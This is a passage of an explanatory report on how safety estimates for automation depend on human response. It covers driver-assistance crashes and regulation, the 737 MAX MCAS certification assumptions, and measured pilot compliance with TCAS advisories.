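The NTSB found two weaknesses in Ford's camera system. A brief look at the road reset the timer for the distraction warning, so a driver could repeatedly look away without triggering it. The system also could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same line of sight, such as a phone held up in front of the driver. The NTSB recommends monitoring that tracks the pattern of glances over a longer period. *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* (Wu, 2026) reports that the NTSB's chair referred to the study by Mueller and colleagues at the board's meeting on the crashes.

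Crashes into stopped vehicles also led NHTSA to open an investigation into Comma's add-on device in September 2026. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the five crashes killed three people and injured 11. The device works in more than 350 car models and is in over 30,000 vehicles, according to TechRadar's *Comma's self-driving car kit faces federal probe*. Fitting it changes both λ and p in a car whose maker never tested the two together. The investigation is at an early stage, and the crashes alone do not establish whether the device, the drivers or both were at fault.

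In a different kind of fatal crash, in Texas in 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden the automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Law360 calls the system Autopilot, but Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, identifies it as Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system.

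The pedal data show what the driver did but not why. The case also reveals a gap in the formula U = λ × p, which counts only occasions when the driver needs to intervene. A full safety estimate must include crashes that drivers cause by intervening when the automation was handling the situation.

### What crash reports cannot show without exposure data

Crash reports, like the reviews of aviation accidents, leave out the times when people stepped in successfully, so p cannot be calculated from them. Wang and Zhou's collection consists of takeovers, but its drivers and most of its systems are different from those in the crash reports, so dividing one number by the other would be meaningless.

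Calculating even a simple crash rate requires knowing how many miles were driven with the system on. Five crashes among Comma's 30,000 vehicles would mean one per 6 million miles if each vehicle had covered 1,000 miles with the system on, but one per 120 million miles if each had covered 20,000.

The same problem affects a collection of videos that prompted a US congressman to ask NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that the videos show 43 drivers asleep at the wheel. They prove that the monitoring does not always prevent sleep, but not how often it fails to.

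Manufacturers have mileage data and sometimes publish it. According to Dnistran's *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, Ford says that drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise in five years. Dividing the known crashes by that figure would give a misleading crash rate, because the crash count is incomplete. NTSB found that Ford's cars do not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deploying, and that manufacturers differ in how many incidents they report and where they get the information. A company that collects better data may therefore seem to have more dangerous cars. Any comparison with manual driving would also have to use similar roads, since motorways have the lowest rate of fatal crashes.

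Redactions remove further information from public crash reports. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla confirmed in its reports to NHTSA that driver assistance was engaged, but it blacked out the account of each crash and the software version. Autopilot slows the car when a driver does not respond to its warnings, so each stop could have been caused by a fault or by this safeguard. The two causes would need different remedies, but the public reports do not show which one applied.

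### UN Regulation 171 and the Dutch approval

In Europe, a manufacturer needs official approval before it sells a driver assistance system. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, sets the rules for level 2 systems. The car must monitor whether the driver is physically and visually engaged, and must warn a driver who is not. It must escalate the warnings and stop if the driver still does not respond. It must also lock drivers out of the system if they stay disengaged too long or too often. Manufacturers may not describe the system in a way that leads people to overestimate it, and must report on its safety once it is in use.

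These requirements address the right problem, and the duty to report could eventually produce the exposure data that crash investigations lack. But the regulation specifies how the car should respond to a disengaged driver without limiting the share of drivers who may fail to handle a hazard. The drivers in Mueller's study adapted to this kind of escalating warning sequence, so a car could give every warning on time while its owner learned to disengage between them.

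In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under the regulation. Despite its name, the system is level 2, and Tesla now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. RDW withheld its safety review at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check whether the evidence on drivers came from owners or trained testers, how long they had used the system, or what happened when it failed. Commercial secrecy may justify withholding software details, but it is a weak reason for withholding how many drivers took part and how many responded in time.

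The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a single national approval could open the way to hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across the EU. *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a Swedish transport authority recommended voting against Tesla's system unless the company removed its ability to exceed speed limits. In November, RDW approved a change that lets the car exceed the limit by at most 10%, down from 50%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). In a 50 km/h zone, the maximum speed falls from 75 to 55 km/h. The lower speed gives an inattentive driver more time to react but does not make the driver more attentive.

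EU member states have not yet voted on the system. Their technical committee only continued its discussion in October, and the next meeting was postponed to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says a vote is possible then. In late November, 12 of the 27 states supported approval, three fewer than Tesla needs, according to Prior's *Tesla (NASDAQ* (2026).

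## What did the 737 MAX show about assumed pilot responses?

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes killed 346 people. A Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused an automatic function to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had foreseen that the function might operate when it should not, and had tested pilots' responses in a simulator. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reconstructs that test and explains why it gave a misleading result.

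### How one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found that these engines tended to push the nose up when the wing was already meeting the air at a high angle (the angle of attack). Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Boeing first intended MCAS for medium speeds and later extended it to low speeds.

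MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, and a high reading from one was enough to make MCAS lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still high five seconds after they stopped trimming, MCAS lowered the nose again.

With a working sensor, lowering the nose reduces the reading, and MCAS returns the stabiliser to its original position. But if the sensor is stuck at a high value, the reading stays high however far the nose drops. MCAS can then undo each trim correction five seconds after the pilots make it.

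### What Boeing tested

Boeing tested unwanted MCAS activation in an engineering flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier.

A faulty angle-of-attack sensor can also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It makes the captain's airspeed and altitude displays disagree with the first officer's, which triggers two more alerts. Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault, so the pilots in the test experienced none of these effects. The stabiliser safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed also left them out.

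Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate how pilots responded to unwanted MCAS activation, regardless of the cause. This has some logic because several faults might activate MCAS, and all would move the stabiliser. But pilots have to identify a problem from everything they see, hear and feel. Boeing's test gave them a malfunction with clear signs, whereas a real sensor fault would also give them a stall warning and conflicting instrument readings. FAA rules already required that crews be able to understand several alerts appearing together.

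Boeing had an early sign that pilots might respond slowly. Fortune (2020) describes a congressional report that found a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation in 2012. The pilot concluded that the condition could be "catastrophic", and an employee asked in an email whether Boeing should raise its risk rating. According to the report, Boeing did not properly address these concerns or tell the FAA about them. Boeing later concluded that crews would typically respond within four seconds.

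A test pilot should be among the quickest to recognise such a fault, so the slow response was a good reason to test more pilots before relying on a four-second response time. However, one response cannot show how long pilots usually take, and Boeing changed MCAS after 2012.

The four-second figure seems to have come from a misuse of flight-test guidance. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) summarises the findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the certification of the MAX. Under FAA guidance, test pilots should allow at least one second to recognise a malfunction, in addition to the delay of one to three seconds that Chandra and colleagues quote. Manufacturers appeared to treat the total, up to four seconds, as the time an airline pilot would need to respond correctly.

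The panel found no studies that supported these times. It also objected that a test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't expect one. Yet manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

### The four assumptions and the "major" grade

Boeing told the NTSB that its assessment of MCAS relied on assumptions that included these four:

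- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted input and could counter it with normal control movements, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately reduce any extra force on the controls by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

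Boeing used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. According to the FAA's flight-test guide, high control forces would not last long because pilots would trim immediately.

Boeing concluded that pilots would notice the trim wheel moving, the change in flight path or the heavier column, and could return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim. It also expected them to recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, which is to hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, move two switches to CUTOUT and then trim by hand. But MCAS stopped trimming after about ten seconds or when the pilots used their trim switches, then started again, so it did not behave like the continuous runaway that Boeing expected pilots to recognise.

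These conclusions determined the hazard classification, the severity grade that sets how rare a failure must be. Manufacturers commonly use the following scale.

| Grade | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly more work, or less control or redundancy | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A crew may be unable to cope reliably, and some people may die | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
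| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |

Boeing classified unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. When the company extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a motion simulator, and the classification stayed the same.

Because Boeing classified unwanted MCAS activation as a major hazard, it only had to show that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for that class. A catastrophic hazard must be 10,000 times rarer than a major one, and no single failure may cause it. If Boeing had classified the activation as catastrophic, it could not have let a single sensor trigger MCAS. Boeing later changed the software to compare the aircraft's two sensors.

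In the formula U = λ × p, a hazard grade limits λ, the rate at which the failure may occur. Boeing graded the effect as only "major" because it assumed that pilots would respond in time, so that p, the share of crews who fail to recover, would be close to zero. This assumption allowed a less reliable design.

### Three crews with the same fault

A faulty sensor activated MCAS on the two flights that crashed and on one that a different Lion Air crew flew in the same aircraft the day before the first crash. The NTSB compared the three flights using preliminary accident reports and flight recorder data.

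| | Lion Air, the day before | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error between the sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Length of first nose-down input | 10 s | 10 s | 9 s |
| Crew's response | Trimmed against several inputs, then cut off the electric trim | Trimmed against more than 20 inputs | Trimmed against two inputs, then cut off the electric trim, but apparently switched it back on |
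| Outcome | Landed | All 189 people died | All 157 people died |

On the first flight, the stick shaker operated from take-off to landing. The crew countered several nose-down inputs before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain moved the switches to CUTOUT, then back to NORMAL, and the problem returned almost immediately. He moved them back to CUTOUT, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They also worked through the checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser.

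After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the system that gives the controls their feel. The NTSB does not list the automatic trimming among the problems he reported.

The next day's crew had the same alerts, and the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. The crew trimmed against two nose-down inputs and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each input, though the last few only partly.

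The pilots kept opposing MCAS for minutes without turning it off, and the aircraft crashed after their corrections became too small. A test that measured only their response to one input would have missed this danger.

After that crash, the FAA ordered an emergency change to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to leave the switches at CUTOUT for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches after the second nose-down input and then appear to have moved them to CUTOUT. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the CUTOUT setting also disables the pilots' electric trim, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder showed two brief electric trim inputs by the pilots, consistent with the switches no longer being at CUTOUT. Five seconds later, the automatic trim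 lowered the nose again.

On all three flights, the first automatic input ran for nine or ten seconds before the crew trimmed against it. The Ethiopian captain began trimming about 12 seconds after the input started, three times the four seconds that Boeing considered typical. Pilots may have pulled on the column sooner, so these may not be their first reactions, but the third assumption was that they would trim immediately.

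The NTSB found that the three crews' responses differed and that none matched Boeing's assumptions. Even the crew who landed needed several inputs to recognise the problem, and they then briefly turned the trim back on. Their flight shows that a crew could survive the fault with the existing procedure, but not that most crews would.

The three flights cannot provide a useful estimate of p. Two of the three crews failed to recover. Even if the three flights had been a random sample, the true share of crews that would fail could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 99%. They were not a random sample, since the crashes drew investigators' attention to all three. The Ethiopian aircraft also had a larger sensor error and an additional alert, so the difference in outcome doesn't show that the crew who landed were better pilots.

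The NTSB thinks the combination of alerts helps explain the pilots' responses. It cites research showing that competing alerts can overload pilots and narrow their attention, which delays their response or leads them to deal with the wrong problem first. It also compares the accidents with the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, in which blocked airspeed probes set off a series of messages that did not help the crew diagnose the fault quickly.

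### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

Ethiopia's final report, which the NTSB received in December 2022, concentrated on MCAS. According to AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*, the French agency BEA said that it and the NTSB had asked Ethiopia to present and analyse the crew's performance more fully. The two agencies had been commenting on drafts since January 2021, but the changes did not satisfy them. The NTSB published its comments separately.

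The request for a closer analysis of the crew's actions is compatible with the NTSB's 2019 criticism of Boeing. The crew might have saved the aircraft by acting differently, and Boeing could still have been wrong to rely on them to do so. The analysis would also help testers. If the crew understood the fault but cut off the electric trim before correcting the aircraft's position, designers might change the order of the procedure. If the alarms kept the crew from understanding the fault, clearer alerts would help more than a new order.

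### The recommendations and the 2020 law

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to require Boeing to reconsider every MAX safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time including all the alerts that might accompany the failure. It also asked the FAA to require the same for other American airliners and to notify foreign regulators. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. It also recommended that the FAA set standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and require airliners to have such systems.

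The need for better methods was known by 2002. A study that year by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, found no way to evaluate the probability of human error with a particular design and judged the existing qualitative methods unsatisfactory.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Three of its provisions concern assumptions about pilots:

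- **Section 115** tells the FAA to write rules for modified versions of existing airliners, such as the MAX. For each significant design change, the manufacturer must assess the effects of failures on the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times, and give the FAA its data and assumptions.
- **Section 119** bars the FAA from certifying a new or modified airliner unless the manufacturer has used realistic response times. These must rest on test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of scientific consensus.
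- **Section 128** contains the requirement to include a varied group of airline pilots, some of them foreign, in operational evaluations.

The ban in section 119 takes effect only the day after the FAA issues the required regulations (Abbott, 2021, *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities*). Those regulations are supposed to follow an expert review, but the section sets no deadline for them and lets the FAA decide which are necessary. The ban could therefore remain inactive for years. When Abbott presented, the FAA was starting to review the literature on how quickly pilots respond to alerts.

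The FAA's notice on using airline pilots in these evaluations is also open to interpretation. In the passage Cardosi and colleagues quote, it defines the participants as FAA pilots "and/or" airline pilots, as appropriate. The FAA staff they interviewed wanted more specific guidance on which pilots to choose.

Requiring test data helps only if the test is fair. DW reports that a US Senate committee accused FAA and Boeing officials of arranging a simulator test to confirm an old assumption about reaction times. A whistleblower alleged that Boeing officials had reminded test pilots to "get right on that pickle switch", meaning the trim switch, before an exercise in which the nose would drop. The pilots reacted in about four seconds. According to VOA, another pilot took about 16 seconds in a separate test, and an FAA staff member corroborated the whistleblower's account in an interview.

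The FAA said the committee's report contained unsubstantiated allegations. The two tests may also have differed in other ways, so coaching may not explain the whole gap between their results. But a pilot who has just been told which switch to press no longer has to diagnose the problem, so the coached result cannot support an assumption about how an unprepared airline crew would respond.

### Is there now a validated method?

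In a 2023 review of 12 official documents about the MAX, GAMA, the manufacturers' association, made 15 recommendations of its own. It acknowledged that no guidance explained how to validate the assumptions about crews in a hazard assessment. It recommended that industry develop one method for checking and documenting those assumptions and another for demonstrating realistic response times, including the effect of surprise.

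GAMA also recommends testing how the crew responds to the failure alone and in combination with the other flight-deck systems, including those the manufacturer has not changed. This would address the main omission in Boeing's test. But the review often favours methods written by industry over new official guidance, and its authors work for the companies that would have to follow either.

GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) gives manufacturers a process for identifying errors a qualified crew might make, including failures to act, in normal and abnormal conditions. GAMA says the process also covers how serious each error would be and how to validate the analysis. Engineers could use it to examine what would happen if a crew treated a sensor fault as an airspeed problem, but a list of possible errors does not show how often crews will make them.

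Official guidance now supports more realistic tests. According to GAMA's 2025 advice on choosing pilots, section 3.3.2 of EASA's AMC 25.1302, Amendment 28, defines a scenario-based approach and explains how to use it. Manufacturers can put crews through a whole mission, part of one, or a single task, depending on what they need to find out.

The FAA's corresponding circular, AC 25.1302-1, distinguishes evaluations from tests. In an evaluation, the equipment doesn't have to match the final design, and a certification official is usually absent. A test requires equipment that conforms to the design, but can take place on a bench or in a simulator. European and American guidance also calls for representative pilots, but doesn't explain in detail how to select them.

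None of this work provides a validated general method for checking assumptions about pilots' responses. In 2024, Cardosi and colleagues still listed the assessment of manufacturers' assumed response times and error rates as a research gap. GAMA's working group recommended a response-time method in 2023, but none of the reports it had published by December 2025 was devoted to that method. Regulators and manufacturers have made progress on parts of the NTSB's request for validation methods, but they do not yet seem to have met it in full.

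Manufacturers can still test a specific assumption without a general method. For MCAS, testers could have used a full flight simulator to send a false angle-of-attack reading to one side soon after take-off, with all the resulting alerts, to airline crews who did not know what would fail. They could have recorded when each crew first trimmed, whether they cut off the automatic trim and whether they kept it off. If the problem defeated half of all crews, testing just five would very probably have revealed it.

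A method that predicts responses to untested failures is harder to validate, because researchers would have to compare its predictions with what crews do in service. Abbott notes that a US government committee recommended requiring airlines to monitor for early signs that a safety assessment's assumptions are wrong. The first Lion Air flight was such a sign, because its crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed. But the aircraft crashed the next day, so monitoring would have helped only if someone had recognised that flight's significance within hours.

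## How much do safety estimates change when measured responses replace assumed ones?

Estimates of collision risk change considerably when researchers put pilots' measured responses into the simulations that engineers use to judge the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). These measurements are available because all large passenger and cargo aircraft carry TCAS, and ground radars have recorded many thousands of occasions on which pilots had to respond to it. Nobody could compare Boeing's assumptions about MCAS with what airline pilots did until the 737 MAX was in service.

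TCAS estimates how soon another aircraft will come closest. It first gives a traffic alert, which helps the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the threat continues, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS only gives the instruction, so the protection depends on how the pilots respond.

### The five-second assumption

The TCAS software assumes that pilots start to respond within 5 seconds and then accelerate up or down at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. If the advisory changes, it assumes they start to respond within 2.5 seconds. According to *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, the assumed acceleration then rises to 0.35 g when pilots have to reverse direction or climb or descend faster.

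An acceleration of 0.25 g changes vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second. If the pilot of an aircraft in level flight starts to respond 5 seconds after the advisory, the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet per minute about 3 seconds later and then moves 25 feet further from its old path every second. If the two aircraft are closest 25 seconds after the advisory, it will have moved about 460 feet by then. If the pilot starts after 10 seconds, it will have moved about 335 feet. Losing 125 feet matters, but the simulations count a near mid-air collision only when aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In this example a late response is therefore still much better than no response, which gives no protection.

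Early simulator tests were encouraging, and Chappell (1988) concluded in *TCAS from a Human Factors Point of View* that pilots could use TCAS, a collision avoidance system, correctly within the response times it allows. In another early experiment, crews responded too strongly and briefly exceeded the commanded vertical speed by an average of 1,200 to 2,300 feet per minute. These pilots knew they were there to try out the system. In service, one large European short-haul airline recorded an advisory about once every 6,500 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years.

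### What radar recordings show

Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, analysed 80,955 encounters that US radars recorded between 2008 and 2016, mostly around large airports. Each began with an advisory to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. By that standard, pilots responded 56% of the time.

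The standard is lenient, since 400 feet per minute is about a quarter of the rate TCAS calls for. It also counts some pilots as responding when they may have done nothing. When two aircraft were approaching parallel runways less than a nautical mile apart, and one was already descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute, that aircraft met the standard before a descend advisory sounded. The response rate to these advisories was 99.98%. It was 4% for climb advisories in the same situation, where complying would have meant abandoning the landing.

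Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, used stricter standards in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*. They examined 1,176 first advisories from a year of radar data over western and central Europe. They could not assess 144 of these because the data lacked the vertical speed limit. They used two methods to assess the rest.

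| | Followed at 8 seconds | Followed at 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Method A: the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Method B: the aircraft has changed its vertical speed as much as the standard response would | 55.0% | 53.7% |

Method A penalizes some pilots who respond correctly. If an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when TCAS issues a climb advisory, even a textbook response will not reach the required climb rate in eight seconds. Method B allows for this. At eight seconds, Method A classed 34% of responses as opposite to the instruction, while Method B classed only 1% that way. Most of the "opposite" responses were to advisories to level off, where a pilot whose aircraft is still climbing or descending may simply be responding late.

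Pilots followed level-off advisories best. They correctly followed at most about a third of climb and descend advisories, whichever method Michalski and Drozdowski used. This is much lower than the American result, mostly because the studies define a correct response differently. Method B also records weak responses, in which the aircraft changed its vertical speed in the right direction but not by enough. At eight seconds, pilots had correctly followed 85 of the 270 climb and descend advisories (31%) and responded weakly to another 104. Counting both gives 70%, which is close to the 62% that Londner and Moss found away from parallel runways.

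An analyst could therefore use either 31% or 70% for the same flights, but the figure has to match how the simulation models pilot responses. If every simulated pilot who responds does so with textbook timing and acceleration, a figure that includes weak responses will make TCAS look safer than it is.

### Why pilots report fewer missed advisories

For *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), EUROCONTROL surveyed pilots online. Of the 3,800 who responded, 1,387 had received an advisory in the previous five years. EUROCONTROL estimated from their answers that pilots had failed to follow about 11% of advisories, far fewer than radar data suggests. Earlier estimates ranged from 1%, based on a keyword search of European incident data, to 35%, based on data that counted inappropriate vertical speeds as well as failures to react.

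Some of the difference between pilot reports and radar data is probably honest error. A pilot who climbed at 800 feet per minute may sincerely report following an instruction to climb at 1,500. Pilots may also forget cases that ended harmlessly, or prefer not to report breaking a rule. Radar is better evidence of how often aircraft match the response assumed in TCAS's design, but it can't show why some don't.

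Pilots in the survey gave 131 explanations. The most common, given 59 times, was that they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye. They also said that the advisory had ended before they could act (20) or that the ground was too close (14). Only six pilots said they had not trusted the system.

### When ignoring an advisory is harmless

TCAS often issues advisories when aircraft are following normal, safe procedures. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of US radar data in which 51% of advisories occurred when the aircraft were separated by 500 feet in altitude, the standard distance between aircraft flying visually and those flying on instruments. Another 12% occurred on approaches to parallel runways, where pilots can often see the aircraft next to them. US guidance lets pilots disregard an advisory if they have definitely identified the other aircraft by eye and can stay clear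 of it, or if they believe complying would be dangerous.

Most of the 80,955 encounters did not require an operator response, and the failure rate p counts only those that did. A 56% response rate therefore doesn't mean that 44% of dangerous encounters went uncorrected.

But pilots also fail to follow advisories in dangerous situations. Aircraft at high altitude close on each other faster and are harder to spot. Above about 29,000 feet, crews had correctly followed only 11 of 68 climb and descend advisories at eight seconds, as judged by Method A. In 50 of the other cases, the response was too weak. EUROCONTROL also reviewed 90 serious losses of separation between aircraft en route, and in two of the seven worst, a crew had not followed an advisory.

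Michalski and Drozdowski examined 38 encounters in which aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other after a climb or descend advisory. The aircraft's average vertical separation was about 450 feet when pilots followed the advisory, 310 feet when they responded too weakly or not at all, and 230 feet when they moved the wrong way. One pair passed with a vertical separation of 24 feet. These averages are rough because the sample was small and pilots followed the advisory in only five encounters.

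### How the response rate changes the risk

Engineers measure the benefit of TCAS with the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Suppose that the ratio is 0.05 when pilots respond and 1 when they do not. If a share r of pilots respond, and they are equally likely to respond in every encounter, the overall ratio is:

R = 0.05r + (1 − r)

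| Pilots who respond | Risk ratio | Compared with full response |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 1× |
| 95% | 0.10 | 2× |
| 66% | 0.37 | 7× |
| 56% | 0.47 | 9× |

If pilots respond to every TCAS alert, the system removes 95% of the collision risk, but if they respond to only 56%, it removes about half. Because the system is very effective when pilots follow it, missing even 5% of alerts nearly doubles the remaining risk. These numbers are illustrative, but any very effective safeguard that needs a person to act will be similarly sensitive to missed responses.

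In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 0.6% flew for at least five minutes with TCAS advisories switched off and 1.4% with TCAS not working. If those flights had no protection, the example's risk ratio would rise from 0.05 to about 0.07, even if pilots responded perfectly.

The calculation also assumes that non-responses are spread evenly across encounters. In every hypothetical case below, 20% of encounters are dangerous and carry 80% of the collision risk, and the average response rate is 56%.

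| Pattern of response | Response in ordinary encounters | Response in dangerous encounters | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 56% | 56% | 0.47 |
| Lower in dangerous encounters | 64% | 24% | 0.70 |
| Higher in dangerous encounters | 50% | 80% | 0.30 |

An analyst who knew only the simple average would report 0.47 each time. The correct average weights each encounter by its risk. In the second row, the weighted response rate is 32% (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 24%), and the formula then gives 0.70. A simple average can therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on whether pilots fail to respond more often in high-risk or low-risk encounters.

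### Predicting the response from the encounter

Londner and Moss tried to find out with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join variables that affect each other's probabilities. They started with 14 variables, including aircraft type, airspace and the positions of the two aircraft, and used an algorithm to search for the set of arrows that best fitted the radar records.

In the chosen network, the probability that a pilot responds to an advisory depends directly on five factors: whether the advisory reverses the aircraft's current climb or descent, whether the aircraft are approaching parallel runways, whether the instruction is to climb or descend, the horizontal separation between the aircraft, and the aircraft's vertical speed. The first two matter most. Pilots responded to only 29% of advisories that told them to reverse a climb or descent.

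The network produces a table with a response probability for each combination. For example, when an aircraft away from parallel runways is roughly level and TCAS tells it to climb, the response probability is 39% if the other aircraft is less than one nautical mile away, 57% at one to two miles and 70% at two to three.

Radar records contain too few near-collisions for a risk calculation, so Londner and Moss simulated almost four million encounters. They used a statistical model of US air traffic that includes many dangerous encounters and weights each by its likelihood. In the journal version of the study, *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (2018), they ran these encounters with the table's individual probabilities, which averaged 66%, and again with 66% for everyone.

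The individual probabilities gave a risk ratio 21% higher when both aircraft had TCAS and 11% higher when only one did. The average response was the same, so the whole difference arose because simulated pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where responding would have helped most.

The difference is probably larger when both aircraft have TCAS, because the same situation can make both crews less likely to respond. If each crew independently ignores 34% of advisories, both ignore them in about 12% of encounters. If both crews ignore 10% in half of the encounters and 58% in the other half, each crew's average is still 34%, but both ignore them in 17% of encounters.

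The 21% figure could overstate the effect. The simulated encounters where a response helped most were typically between aircraft flying level toward each other. The response probabilities for these encounters came from real encounters in the same rows of the table, but some of those were harmless, such as aircraft taking off side by side in view of each other. A pilot who ignored TCAS during such a takeoff might well obey it in a head-on conflict. Londner and Moss acknowledge this mismatch.

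Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. Every simulated pilot who responded did so after exactly five seconds with the standard acceleration, although the European data show many weak responses. So the study gives good evidence that a flat average can mislead, but weaker evidence that 21% is the right correction. In the illustrative formula, replacing full response with a flat 66% multiplies the risk by about seven, a far bigger change than the further 21%.

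### Designing for pilots who vary

Measured pilot behaviour has already led to changes in TCAS. An older version often gave pilots the instruction "adjust vertical speed", and many increased it when they should have reduced it. Version 7.1 replaced that instruction with "level off". It can also now detect when two aircraft stay within 100 feet of each other in altitude because one is not following its advisory, and reverse the instruction to the other aircraft. EUROCONTROL also considered letting the autopilot fly the advisory, and found that this was the only measure available on the flight deck that could limit the harm when pilots fail to respond correctly.

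Researchers have also tried to make the decision logic less dependent on a standard pilot. One approach designs the logic using a pilot model whose delay varies at random, so that it favours instructions that still work when the pilot responds late. Tang, Piera and Baruwa (2015) studied how different response times affect collisions that TCAS itself can cause, in *A discrete-event modeling approach for the analysis of TCAS-induced collisions*. They note that TCAS predicts aircraft paths without explicitly representing variation in response times.

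A better pilot model could change which instruction is best. Suppose climbing would be slightly safer than descending if every pilot obeyed, but pilots are much more likely to obey an instruction to descend. A designer who assumes full response will choose the climb and get the less safe system. Comparisons between two products can have the same problem, because assuming the same response rate for every advisory favours the product whose advisories pilots ignore when they matter most.

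Drones have no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft, so large drones that share airspace with airliners need a detect-and-avoid system, which tracks traffic and either warns a remote pilot or manoeuvres by itself. Under the US technical standard, DO-365, the system is meant to keep the drone "well clear" of other aircraft, a larger distance than TCAS protects. Broadly, aircraft are too close if they are, or soon will be, within 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically. An early alert gives the remote pilot time to choose a manoeuvre and contact air traffic control, while a later warning calls for immediate action.

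The remote pilot therefore has more to decide than an airline pilot who hears "climb". To validate the standard, NASA put pilots at simulated ground stations and measured their response times and choice of manoeuvres. MIT Lincoln Laboratory used such data to build a pilot model that varies both randomly across large numbers of simulated encounters. This is better than assuming that every pilot responds in five seconds, because people are tested before the system enters service and the simulation keeps their variability. Its weakness is that participants expect conflicts. Radar records from drones in routine service would show whether remote pilots respond as well when an alert comes after weeks without one.

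### Reference drivers for automated cars

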